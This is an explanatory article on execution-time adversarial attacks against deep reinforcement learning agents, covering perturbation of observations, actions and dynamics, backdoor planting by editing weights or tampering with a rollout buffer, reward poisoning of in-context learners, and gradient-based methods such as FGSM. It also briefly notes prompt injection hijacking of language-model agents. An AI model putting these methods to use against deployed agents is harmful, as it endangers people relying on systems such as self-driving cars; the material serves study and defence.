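# Execution-time adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning and how to classify them

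## What a trained agent does, and which attacks happen at execution time

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a series of decisions. The network acts, a numerical reward scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that it collects more reward. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on such systems, mentions uses that include Atari games, the defence of computer networks, power grids and driving. As with neural networks in general, a small, well-chosen change to the input can completely alter the output. An execution-time adversarial attack deliberately tries to make the agent fail after training, when its behaviour is fixed and it is in use. Many authors call this period test time, inference time or deployment. The agent under attack is the victim, and whoever or whatever carries out the attack is the adversary.

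In *The Faults in Our π\*s*, an early survey of the field, Behzadan and Munir (2018) date the first reports of such attacks to early 2017. They distinguish the subject from safe reinforcement learning, which tries to keep an agent from learning behaviour that breaks given rules. Even if a driving agent has provably learned to avoid collisions, an adversary who tampers with its sensors can still force it into one. Researchers usually describe an attack by what the adversary acts through, what it knows and what it wants, and all three depend on a basic model of an agent interacting with its surroundings in a loop.

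### The loop

One example of a trained agent is a network that drives a car. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes driving networks trained in a simulator on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the developers hope to put one into real traffic. The networks learned without human driving data, through self-play in which copies of the same agent drove among one another.

At each time step $t$, say every tenth of a second, the world is in some state $s_t$, which includes the position and speed of every vehicle, the phase of the traffic lights, and how wet the road is. The agent receives only an observation $x_t$ of that state, such as camera images and a speed reading, and uses it to pick an action $a_t$, such as how much to steer and brake. The world then moves to a next state $s_{t+1}$, which depends on the action and on everything else going on. During training, the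 agent also receives a reward $r_t$, perhaps a small positive number for progress and a large negative one for a crash.

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R$ is the reward function. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

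In an MDP the agent observes the state itself, which a car cannot do. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set $X$ of possible observations and a function $O(x \mid s)$ that gives the probability of observing $x$ in state $s$. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe an office robot that sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. If the robot chooses each action from its latest observation alone, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. They propose that the robot keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and update it after every move.

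Their worked example has four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts on one of those three with equal probability, and its moves go in the intended direction nine times in ten. After it tries to move east once and does not see the goal, the probability that it is on the first square falls from a third to 0.1, and the probabilities for the second and fourth rise to 0.45 each. Deep agents often use a cruder method. The Atari player in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) took the last four screen images as one input.

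The policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns observations into actions, with $\pi(a \mid x)$ for the probability of action $a$ given observation $x$. In deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network, or it follows directly from one. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, which is the sum of rewards from time $t$ onwards with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

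The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that arrives in 15 steps is worth 0.86 now if $\gamma = 0.99$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and steps of a tenth of a second, the agent in effect plans about two seconds ahead.

Two expectations follow from the return. The value of a state is the return to expect from there under the policy, and the Q-value is the return to expect after taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards:

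$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

As the car nears a red light, braking has a high Q-value and accelerating a low one. On an empty straight road, the two values may be almost equal. The gap between them measures how much expected return the agent would lose by choosing the wrong action at that moment, which is as useful to an adversary as to the agent.

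A deep Q-network (DQN), introduced by Mnih and colleagues, estimates the Q-value of every available action in one pass. The agent takes the action with the largest estimate, except for occasional random moves during training that help it explore.

An actor-critic agent has an actor, which gives a probability for each action, and a critic, which estimates the value of the state. *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (2016) uses a single network with two outputs, one for each. The agent draws its action from the actor's probabilities. The critic's estimate helps to improve the actor during training but is not used to choose actions.

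### Small changes to a network's input

Either way, the action depends on a few numbers that a network computes from its input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change those numbers. Researchers first studied such inputs in image classifiers, where they turn a correct label into a wrong one. Behzadan and Munir reasoned that a DQN has essentially the structure of a classifier, with actions in place of labels, and should share the weakness. Suppose a driving agent's network estimates the value of braking at 4.1 and of accelerating at 4.0. A perturbation $\delta$ that raises the second estimate relative to the first by more than 0.1 makes the car accelerate instead of brake.

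"Slightly" needs a definition. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write the adversary's problem as finding the altered input $x'$ that changes the output of the network $f$ the most while staying close to the original $x$:

$$\max_{x'} \ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x' \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

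Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between two outputs, the norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_p$ measures the size of a change, and $\epsilon$ bounds that size. An adversary with access to the network usually finds $x'$ by following its gradient.

The choice of norm determines which changes a bound $\epsilon$ allows. The input to the Atari DQN is four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If these are scaled from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the $L_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest single change, lets the adversary shift every number by up to 0.01. The $L_2$ norm measures straight-line distance, and shifting every number by 0.01 gives a distance of 1.68, far over the bound. The $L_0$ norm counts how many numbers changed, regardless of how much, so it suits an adversary who can repaint a small patch however it likes.

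A norm bound is an imperfect stand-in for what an adversary could get away with. Standen and colleagues describe attacks that rotate the image or swap its colours. These are huge changes by any of the norms above, yet a person would adapt to them easily.

According to *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022), attacks on trained agents work largely by pushing observations outside the range the victim saw in training. If so, the network had no chance to learn a sensible response to them.

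### Attacks that change the policy, and attacks that leave it alone

Murphy's overview separates two processes that run at different speeds. In the fast one, the agent observes and acts. In the slow one, a learning algorithm updates the network's parameters $\theta$ from recorded observations, actions and rewards. Both run during training. For execution time, most of the literature considers the case where only the fast process still runs, so the adversary faces what *Adversarial Cheap Talk* calls "a fully trained, static policy".

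Training-time attacks target the learning process. Data poisoning corrupts the experience from which the agent learns, and reward poisoning corrupts the rewards in particular. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim as getting the agent to learn a policy the adversary has chosen instead of the optimal one. It also notes that an adversary often has no way to interfere with training. An execution-time attack doesn't need access to training, although it may need other kinds of access.

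Backdoors sit awkwardly between the two. An adversary plants a backdoor in the policy in advance, the agent behaves normally for as long as nothing unusual happens, and a trigger in the observation later sets off the behaviour that the adversary wanted. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, write the triggered observation as

$$\tilde{s} = (1 - m) \circ s + m \circ \Delta$$

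where the mask $m$ is 1 at the positions that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, $\Delta$ holds the trigger's values, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. In one of their attacks the trigger is a white pixel in the corner of the screen. It can also be a piece of behaviour: *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes an earlier attack, BackdooRL, in which an opponent's sequence of moves activates the backdoor.

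When a planted backdoor activates, it looks just like an execution-time attack. If a sticker on a road sign makes a car swerve, the sticker could be a backdoor trigger or an adversarial example that works on a network trained without tampering. An investigator can't tell which from the swerve alone.

Knowing whether the adversary was present during training also doesn't settle whether an attack happens at execution time. Vyas and colleagues built one backdoor, TrojanentRL, by tampering with the rollout buffer, a software component that stores the agent's recent experience for the learning algorithm. Any agent that developers train or retrain with the tampered component picks up the backdoor. Their other attack, InfrectroRL, needs no training. It selects one neuron per layer of a finished network to act as a switch and edits the weights directly, which takes minutes of computing time. An adversary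 could then upload the altered copy to a public repository under a name close to the original's. The two attacks rivalled the best training-time backdoors on six Atari games.

A more reliable test is whether the adversary changed the policy. InfrectroRL takes place after training but still counts as a backdoor attack, because it alters the network that the developers trained. An execution-time attack leaves the parameters $\theta$ unchanged, so the adversary has to change something outside the network.

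### Why changing the reward usually achieves nothing

Rewards are an obvious target during training because they define what the agent learns to do. Behzadan and Munir describe a car whose reward depends on its GPS-measured distance from the destination. An attacker who fakes the GPS signal causes the car to receive wrong rewards, so it learns to navigate wrongly.

If an adversary fakes the same rewards after training, the car drives as before, because the policy maps observations to actions and doesn't take the reward as an input. A wrong reward could affect the actions only through a parameter update, and no updates happen at execution time. For this reason, Schott and colleagues leave reward changes out of their account of robustness. The fake GPS signal may still do harm if the policy also observes the car's position, but then the adversary has attacked the observation. Researchers still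 use the return to measure how much harm an attack has done, and many adversaries try to lower it by changing how the victim behaves.

This argument fails if the agent keeps learning during use. Standen and colleagues warn that in online training, where an agent updates itself during execution, an adversary can shape the data the agent collects and so teach it a poor policy. Reward attacks then become fully effective again, and other kinds of attack gain a second effect. For example, an adversary that overrides the car's steering causes immediate trouble, but it also creates a false record of what the car's chosen action led to, and the car later learns from that record.

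Agents that learn without changing their parameters are another, subtler exception. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) studies a transformer, the type of network behind language models, whose input includes its own recent states, actions and rewards. The transformer uses this record to infer which actions earn high rewards in a new task. Its weights stay frozen throughout, so falsifying its rewards is an execution-time attack by the test above, but it still misleads the agent because the rewards are part of the input.

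The paper's adversary sees the true reward and replaces it on a set fraction of the time steps, with a penalty if the replacement is too far from the true value. In the simplest tasks, which are repeated choices among a few options with unknown payoffs, it learns a fixed amount to add to the reward of each option. The paper also trains the agent against a population of such adversaries. In the choice tasks, the agent trained this way did significantly better under a learned attack than standard algorithms, including some designed for contaminated rewards. A reward attack can therefore work on an agent only if the reward can influence a later action, through either the agent's parameters or its input.

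### Where an adversary can reach into the loop

If a policy has stopped learning and takes no rewards as input, the following attack points remain. A team of agents that exchange messages has one more attack point than a lone agent.

| Point on the loop | What the adversary does | Example with the driving agent | Attack vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation $x_t$ | Changes what the policy receives; the true state stays as it was | A laser dazzles the camera | Observation perturbation |
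| Action $a_t$ | Changes the chosen action before it takes effect | Full braking arrives as half braking | Action perturbation |
| State $s_t$, transition $T$, next state $s_{t+1}$ | Changes the world or how it responds | Someone moves obstacles on the road | Dynamics perturbation |
| Other participants | Makes only legal moves of its own | Another driver cuts in and slows down | Adversarial opponent |
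| Messages between agents | Alters a message or sends a false one | A nearby car reports a clear junction that isn't clear | Attack on communication |

Schott and colleagues split the third row by timing. An adversary can alter the state after the agent chooses its action but before the world responds, so that the action no longer fits the situation. It can also replace the response itself, or alter the next state after the response, in which case the agent gets an observation of the altered world before it acts again. All three attacks require control over the environment. In a simulator, perturbing an observation or an action is much easier, since the experimenter only has to edit a list of numbers as it passes between functions.

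The same authors point out that perturbing the dynamics at a single step affects everything that follows, while perturbing an observation affects the future only if it changes the action at that step. The claim about observations holds for policies that use only the latest observation, the form they use for simplicity. An agent with a memory may carry a false observation forward and act on it later, so Standen and colleagues suggest that adversaries could target the memory.

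The attack in the fourth row requires no tampering. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports that the Tartu driving networks relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, even when no one was trying to exploit them. A hostile driver could take advantage of that reliance.

The rows of the table are not fully separate, because an attack's row can depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto count a robot's sensors and motors as part of the environment, because they treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside it. In an exercise, they also ask whether the actions in driving are the positions of the pedals and wheel, the forces at the tyres, or the twitches of the driver's muscles. An adversary who weakens the brakes perturbs the action if the action is defined as a force at the tyres. If it is defined as a pedal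 position, the pedal still moves exactly as the agent chose, so the adversary has perturbed the dynamics.

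## How attacks on classifiers are classified, and what a sequential agent adds

Much of the vocabulary for attacks on trained agents comes from earlier work on classifiers. A classifier gives an input a label, such as "spam" for an email, and its task ends there. A group at Berkeley published a taxonomy of attacks on classifiers in 2006, about a decade before the first reports of attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents. Later taxonomies for classifiers kept much of its structure, and taxonomies for agents borrowed from those.

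### Spam filters and their attackers

The fuller version of the Berkeley taxonomy is *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). It deals with classifiers that sort inputs into two classes, harmful and benign, as spam filters and intrusion detectors do. A false negative lets harmful input through, and a false positive blocks benign input. The taxonomy has three axes:

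- **Influence.** A causative attack controls some of the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes that the classifier already makes.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets harmful input through as false negatives. An availability attack denies service, usually by causing false positives.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one particular input. An indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of inputs.

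This gives eight classes of attack, although the authors regard each axis as a spectrum, specificity most of all.

A spammer can use either kind of attack on the first axis against the same filter. In a causative attack, the spammer rearranges the words of a planned advertisement into a harmless message and sends that first. A filter that looks only at individual words can't tell the two apart, so after retraining on the harmless message it may let the advertisement through. In an exploratory attack, the spammer rewrites the advertisement, for example by swapping common spam words for rarer synonyms.

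An execution-time attack on an agent is exploratory in this sense, because it doesn't change the trained policy. The second axis, integrity versus availability, applies less well to agents. A car that fails to brake might count as an integrity failure and a car that stops for no reason as an availability failure, but a car that drifts into the wrong lane fits neither. Barreno and colleagues kept to two classes partly because they found it hard to extend the error analysis to more.

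They also describe the attack as a game. The defender picks a learning method, the attacker picks a way of producing the inputs $E$ that the trained classifier $f$ will face, and the total cost is

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in E} C(x, f(x), y)$$

where $y$ is the correct label for input $x$, and $C$ is the cost of answering $f(x)$. Each input adds its own term, and the answer to one email has no effect on what the next email contains. The authors do mention a repeated version of the game, in which both players know what happened in earlier rounds and try to keep their accumulated costs low. An attacker can then learn from a failed message and write a better one. But the rounds affect each other only through what the players learn.

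### Goals, knowledge and capability

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, moved from two classes to many and considered only attacks at test time. They list four goals, here applied to a network that reads handwritten digits:

1. **Confidence reduction:** the network still reads a 3 as a 3, but with less certainty.
2. **Misclassification:** the network reads the 3 as any other digit.
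3. **Targeted misclassification:** the adversary produces some input, perhaps a mere pattern of speckles, that the network reads as an 8.
4. **Source/target misclassification:** the adversary starts from a particular image of a 3 and makes the network read it as an 8.

Later authors often use "targeted" for the fourth goal as well. Sometimes only one pair of labels matters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign.

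According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the literature had not explored the first goal at all. This makes sense if a system acts on the top label and ignores its confidence. An actor-critic agent, however, samples its action from the network's probabilities. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of braking at a red light from 0.95 to 0.70. Braking is still the most likely action, but the car now fails to brake six times as often.

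Papernot and colleagues combine these goals with five levels of knowledge, in roughly descending order of strength. The strongest adversary has the training data and the network's architecture and parameters. The second has the architecture and parameters but no data. The third has only data similar to the training data, which it can use to train a substitute network. The fourth can submit inputs and see the network's outputs. The weakest can only collect pairs of inputs and outputs, without choosing the inputs. Their own attack assumes the second level. It made a standard digit-reading network output the chosen wrong digit 97% of the time, altering 4.02% of the pixels on average.

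Biggio and colleagues add the adversary's capability in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017). They assume a rational adversary with a goal, some knowledge of the classifier and a limited ability to manipulate data. From these three assumptions, an analyst can work out the optimal attack, meaning the changes to the training or test data that best serve the goal. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli split knowledge into four components: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm with its objective, and the trained parameters. A gray-box adversary knows some of these, while a black-box adversary lacks any substantial knowledge of them but can query the system. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box adversary effectively knows something about the training data. For example, someone who attacks a pedestrian detector can guess that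 it was trained on pictures of pedestrians.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to unify such schemes in its report AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It keeps integrity and availability as goals and adds privacy, for attacks that extract training data or details of the model. It lists six capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the test data and the source code; the ability to query the model; and "label limit", which marks whether an adversary who poisons training data can also choose its labels.

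Adversarial examples are evasion attacks. They happen at deployment, violate integrity and require control of test data. The adversary may have full knowledge of the system (white-box), partial knowledge (gray-box) or almost none (black-box).

Vassilev and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the types of learning, but none of their six attacker capabilities properly describes changing a model's output before it takes effect. They also briefly discuss agents built from language models, in which software repeatedly prompts a model, carries out the step it selects and puts the result into the next prompt. They warn that someone who hijacks such an agent could make it run code or leak data. They deal with these attacks mainly through existing categories such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and they describe security research on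 agents as still in its early stages.

### When the target keeps acting

An agent's action influences its next observation, whereas a classifier's label has no influence on the next image it receives. This difference greatly affects how much harm a single perturbation can do.

An adversary that may alter one image in a hundred can lower a classifier's accuracy on that batch by at most one percentage point. Now suppose a driving agent earns a reward of 1 at each of a hundred steps. If the adversary alters only the observation at step 10, and this causes a crash that ends the episode, the agent loses the remaining 90 rewards.

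Feedback can also help the victim. If a false observation makes the car steer slightly wrong for a tenth of a second, the next, unaltered observation shows the car out of position and the policy corrects it. Changing an agent's action may therefore achieve nothing, whereas an attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as it produces a wrong label, because no later step corrects the label.

This gives the adversary a reason to choose when to attack. According to Standen and colleagues, the first attack of this kind altered the observation at every time step, and later ones did their damage by altering fewer observations. An adversary attacking a video classifier also has to choose which frames to alter, since some of these attacks alter only a few frames and others alter all of them, as Vassilev and colleagues note. Standen and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they call the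 question of when to attack unique to deep reinforcement learning. But a classifier's output on the first frames doesn't change the rest of the video, whereas an adversary attacking an agent has to consider where the agent will go next.

Mistakes are also harder to define for an agent. Papernot and colleagues could compare the network's answer with the digit a person sees, but an agent's actions have no such labels. A car may be able to pass a parked van equally well at two slightly different distances, so an attack that switches it from one to the other changes the output without doing harm. Researchers therefore usually measure the agent's return.

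The return also has a weakness as a measure, because it combines everything that happens in an episode. Standen and colleagues point out that when an attack changes the victim's action, a low return could mean either that the forced action was itself disastrous or that the victim coped badly with the unfamiliar situation that followed. They suggest measuring regret, the gap between the action taken and the best one available in hindsight. High regret at the moment of attack would point to the forced action, and high regret in the steps afterwards to the victim's response.

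An adversary can also attack an agent through other agents. An adversarial opponent acts through an ordinary channel, much as a spammer does by sending ordinary email. Attackers can also evade real classifiers with simple techniques. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used techniques such as cropping and blurring images.

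A spammer writes the input that a spam filter reads, whereas a rival driver changes the traffic situation, which the victim's cameras record accurately. The rival can also react to the victim over many steps, so no single observation has to look suspicious. *Know Your Enemy* tested whether standard classification methods, given only the victim's observations, could recognise an opponent trained to exploit the victim. From a single time step, their accuracy was at most about 71%.

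When the victim is a team, the adversary also has to choose which member to attack. In the later version of their survey (ACM Computing Surveys, 2025), Standen and colleagues say attacks on teams are complex because their effects spread over time and from agent to agent. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) developed methods for choosing which agent to attack, which message to alter and when. Choosing the message this way did at least as well as choosing at random in almost all scenarios. The full set of methods, which also included new ways of computing the perturbation, made attacks more effective in only half of the thirty scenarios tested.

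### Attack vector, information and objective

In the 2023 version of the survey, Standen and colleagues propose classifying attacks on agents by the attack vector, the adversary's information about the victim, and the objective. They had reviewed 57 papers on execution-time attacks and defences and found that earlier taxonomies for agents had no category for attacks on communication or for hostile opponents.

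The division into three resembles Biggio and colleagues' capability, knowledge and goal. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (2019) had also already specified attacks by the adversary's objective, available actions and information, for the case where someone falsifies the costs from which an agent learns. Standen and colleagues add a breakdown of capability. At execution time a lone classifier takes in only its input, so capability means which inputs the adversary can change and by how much. An agent can be attacked through several channels, and the survey names five attack vectors. Two are observation perturbation and action perturbation. In a third, communication perturbation, the adversary intercepts and alters a message between agents. In a fourth, malicious communications, the adversary sends messages of its own. The fifth, natural adversarial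 examples, is the survey's name for the method of an adversarial opponent, whose ordinary actions lead the victim into situations it handles badly.

The list has no vector for directly changing the environment's dynamics, which Schott and colleagues treat as a separate kind of attack. Standen and colleagues do mention that an adversary may have to alter the environment to perturb an observation, for example by placing a printed patch in the camera's view.

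Attacks can be divided into three kinds by the information the adversary uses about the victim. A white-box adversary has access to the victim's network. A black-box adversary does not, but may be able to watch or query the victim. A third kind of adversary uses no information about the victim and, for example, rotates the camera image or adds noise to the actions.

The survey distinguishes four kinds of attack by their objective. An untargeted attack aims for any change in the victim's behaviour. An action-based attack tries to make the victim take a specific action, such as braking immediately. A state-based attack tries to steer the victim towards a particular state, such as being in a certain car park. A reward-based attack tries to lower the victim's return or raise the adversary's own.

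An attacker who has a copy of a self-driving car's network might shine a laser at its camera to make it drive to a chosen side street. This attack is an observation perturbation with white-box information and a state-based objective. A rival driver who has only watched the car might try to make it arrive late by driving in a way that disrupts it. This attack uses natural adversarial examples, with black-box information and a reward-based objective.

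The survey cites 27 papers on reward-based attacks, 15 on untargeted attacks, 4 on state-based attacks and 3 on action-based attacks, with a few papers listed under more than one objective. These counts suggest that researchers have concentrated on the reward-based objective, which Standen and colleagues call unique to reinforcement learning. The action-based objective, the rarest, comes directly from attacks on classifiers in which the attacker chooses the wrong label.

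Put side by side, the two sets of concepts match in some places and not in others:

| Attack on a classifier | Attack on a trained agent | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering a test input | Observation perturbation | Closely at one step; after that, a changed action also changes later inputs |
| Any wrong label | Any change in the victim's action (untargeted) | Partly: a wrong label is always an error, but a different action may cost nothing |
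| A chosen wrong label | A chosen action (action-based) | Closely |
| Lower confidence | Lower probability of the usual action | Partly: it changes behaviour directly if the agent draws its actions at random |
| High total cost over many inputs | Low return (reward-based) | Partly: errors add up in both, but only an agent's errors cause further errors |
| Choosing which video frames to alter | Choosing when to attack | Partly: the video doesn't react to the classifier |
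| Spam written to pass a filter | Adversarial opponent, malicious communications | Partly: a spam message is a single input, while an opponent or a false teammate can react over many steps |
| Altering messages between networks that identify an object together | Communication perturbation | Closely for one exchange of messages |
| None | Action perturbation | |
| None | Dynamics perturbation | |
| None | A chosen state (state-based) | |

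The row on messages between networks comes from the survey itself. One of its 57 papers concerns a supervised system in which several networks view an object from different angles and exchange messages to identify it, and an adversary alters those messages. An attack on communication therefore requires several networks, but they don't have to be agents that act over time.

The three entries without a counterpart all depend on feedback. If someone overwrites a classifier's label after the network has produced it, the network plays no further part, so we learn nothing about its weaknesses from the attack. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform around a model to ordinary cybersecurity. Overwriting an agent's action is different because it can put the agent in a state that training never prepared it for, and the network must then act from that state.

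The agent scheme also omits some attacks on classifiers. Extracting training data from a model, which NIST classes as a privacy attack, fits none of the four objectives, even though an agent's network could also leak information about its training.

### Are attacks on agents a subclass of attacks on classifiers?

Attacks on agents are commonly treated as an application of attacks on classifiers. This is reasonable for a single decision, where a DQN works much like a classifier, as Behzadan and Munir pointed out. Standen and colleagues likewise describe evasion as the supervised-learning name for observation perturbation.

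For whole episodes, however, the inclusion runs the other way, because any classifier can be written as an agent whose episodes last one step. The state is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input and its correct label. The agent observes only $x$, its action is a label, and it receives a reward of 1 if the label equals $y$ and 0 otherwise. Then the episode ends. If an adversary replaces $x$ by $\nu(x)$, the expected return of the policy $\pi$ is

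$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\pi(\nu(x)) = y\}\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is exactly the classifier's accuracy under an evasion attack. So every evasion attack on a classifier is an observation perturbation against a one-step agent. With only one step, the adversary has no later moment to wait for and no later state to steer towards.

An entire episode is also a function, with a list of perturbations as its input and the return as its output, and one could defend the subclass claim on that basis. But that function includes the environment as well as the network. The adversary may have no model of the environment, and the environment may be partly random. An adversary who fixes the whole list in advance also cannot respond to what the victim does.

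The difference affects which attack is best. Suppose a car is approaching its motorway exit. The perturbation that changes the network's output most might make the car brake suddenly and lose two seconds. Another perturbation changes the output less but keeps the car in its lane a moment too long, so it misses the exit and loses twenty minutes. An adversary that scores each step as if it were attacking a classifier would choose the first perturbation.

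McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the adversary's problem more accurately by showing that it is itself a Markov decision process, which they call a meta-MDP. The adversary's actions are its manipulations, and its environment is the victim together with the victim's own environment. The result covers attacks on states, observations, actions and rewards, including attacks that must remain stealthy. The adversary can find an optimal attack with standard reinforcement learning techniques, either by planning in polynomial time or by learning from a polynomial number of samples. Such guarantees usually depend on the number of possible states, which is enormous for a victim that sees camera images, so in practice an adversary has to approximate the optimal attack.

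Methods from the classifier literature are still useful within this larger problem. Once the adversary has decided which action it wants and when, finding an altered image that produces that action is an ordinary evasion attack.

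## Attacks on what the agent observes

Suppose a car is driving one metre from a wall on its right. An adversary alters only the position reading on its way to the policy, so that the wall seems to be three metres away. The policy steers right, towards where the false reading places the middle of the lane, and the car hits the wall.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) introduces the standard formal model of these attacks with a similar example, a car with a wrong GPS reading.

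### A model in which only the observation changes

Their state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) adds two things to an ordinary MDP. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$. The set $B(s)$ contains the false states that the adversary may show when the true state is $s$. It usually holds only near neighbours of $s$, such as readings within a sensor's margin of error, since an adversary without limits would make the problem trivial. In the notation used so far, the whole model is the tuple $(S, A, B, R, T, \gamma)$. The value of a state under attack satisfies

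$$\tilde V(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

The adversary $\nu$ appears only inside the policy. The transition probabilities and the reward still depend on the true state $s$, so even a large change to the observation has no effect unless it changes the agent's decision.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage. Let $\tilde V$ now be the value under the most harmful adversary that $B$ allows. Then

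$$\max_{s} \big[V^\pi(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_{s} \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \tfrac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] \max |R|$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is 0 if two distributions over actions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, yet no attack can reduce the discounted return by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if the adversary can shift the action probabilities by no more than about one percentage point. For a DQN, which always takes its highest-valued action, the distance is either 0 or 1, so the bound implies only that an agent loses nothing if the attack never changes its actions.

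A POMDP can describe a sensor that errs at random with known probabilities, but not an adversary who chooses the errors based on the victim's policy. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the policy that would be optimal without an attack earns no reward under attack, because the adversary always shows it the wrong state and it always takes the wrong action. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some reward. Zhang and colleagues also prove two results about policies without memory. In some state-adversarial MDPs (SA-MDPs), no deterministic policy can match a certain random one in every state, which never happens in an ordinary MDP. In some SA-MDPs, no policy is best in every state.

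Their adversary is also memoryless, which suits attacks that compute each perturbation from the current image and a frozen network. An adversary designed to minimize the agent's return, like the one in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), must account for how each false observation affects later steps.

### From a gradient to a perturbation

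The adversary still has to find a harmful observation inside $B(s)$. Most attacks start from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised for image classifiers:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, which measures how badly a network with parameters $\theta$ does on input $x$ when the right answer is $y$. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the loss. The method moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss.

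An agent has no correct labels, so Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used the victim's top-ranked action as $y$, assuming that a trained agent usually acts well. A DQN outputs only its top action, which stays the same under almost any infinitesimal change to the input, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. They therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities to compute the attack, while the victim continued to pick its top action.

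A small example shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose an agent sees one grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, which gives 7,056 inputs between 0 and 1. It chooses between braking and accelerating by a weighted sum of the pixels, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. For the current image, the sum favours braking by 0.3. If the adversary moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, the sum falls by

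$$\epsilon \times 0.01 \times 7{,}056 = 70.56\,\epsilon$$

The preference for braking disappears at $\epsilon = 0.3 / 70.56 \approx 0.00425$, or about 1.1 grey levels per pixel on the usual 255-level scale. The car accelerates at any larger $\epsilon$.

If each pixel instead moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in the sum is only $0.01 \times \sqrt{7{,}056} \times \epsilon = 0.84\,\epsilon$, which is 84 times smaller than the adversary's. The adversary could also flip 30 pixels from black to white or the reverse, depending on the sign of each pixel's weight. In this example, that takes the same total amount of change as the adversary's small shift to every pixel. With unequal weights, flipping a few pixels is more efficient because the adversary can pick the ones whose weights are largest in magnitude.

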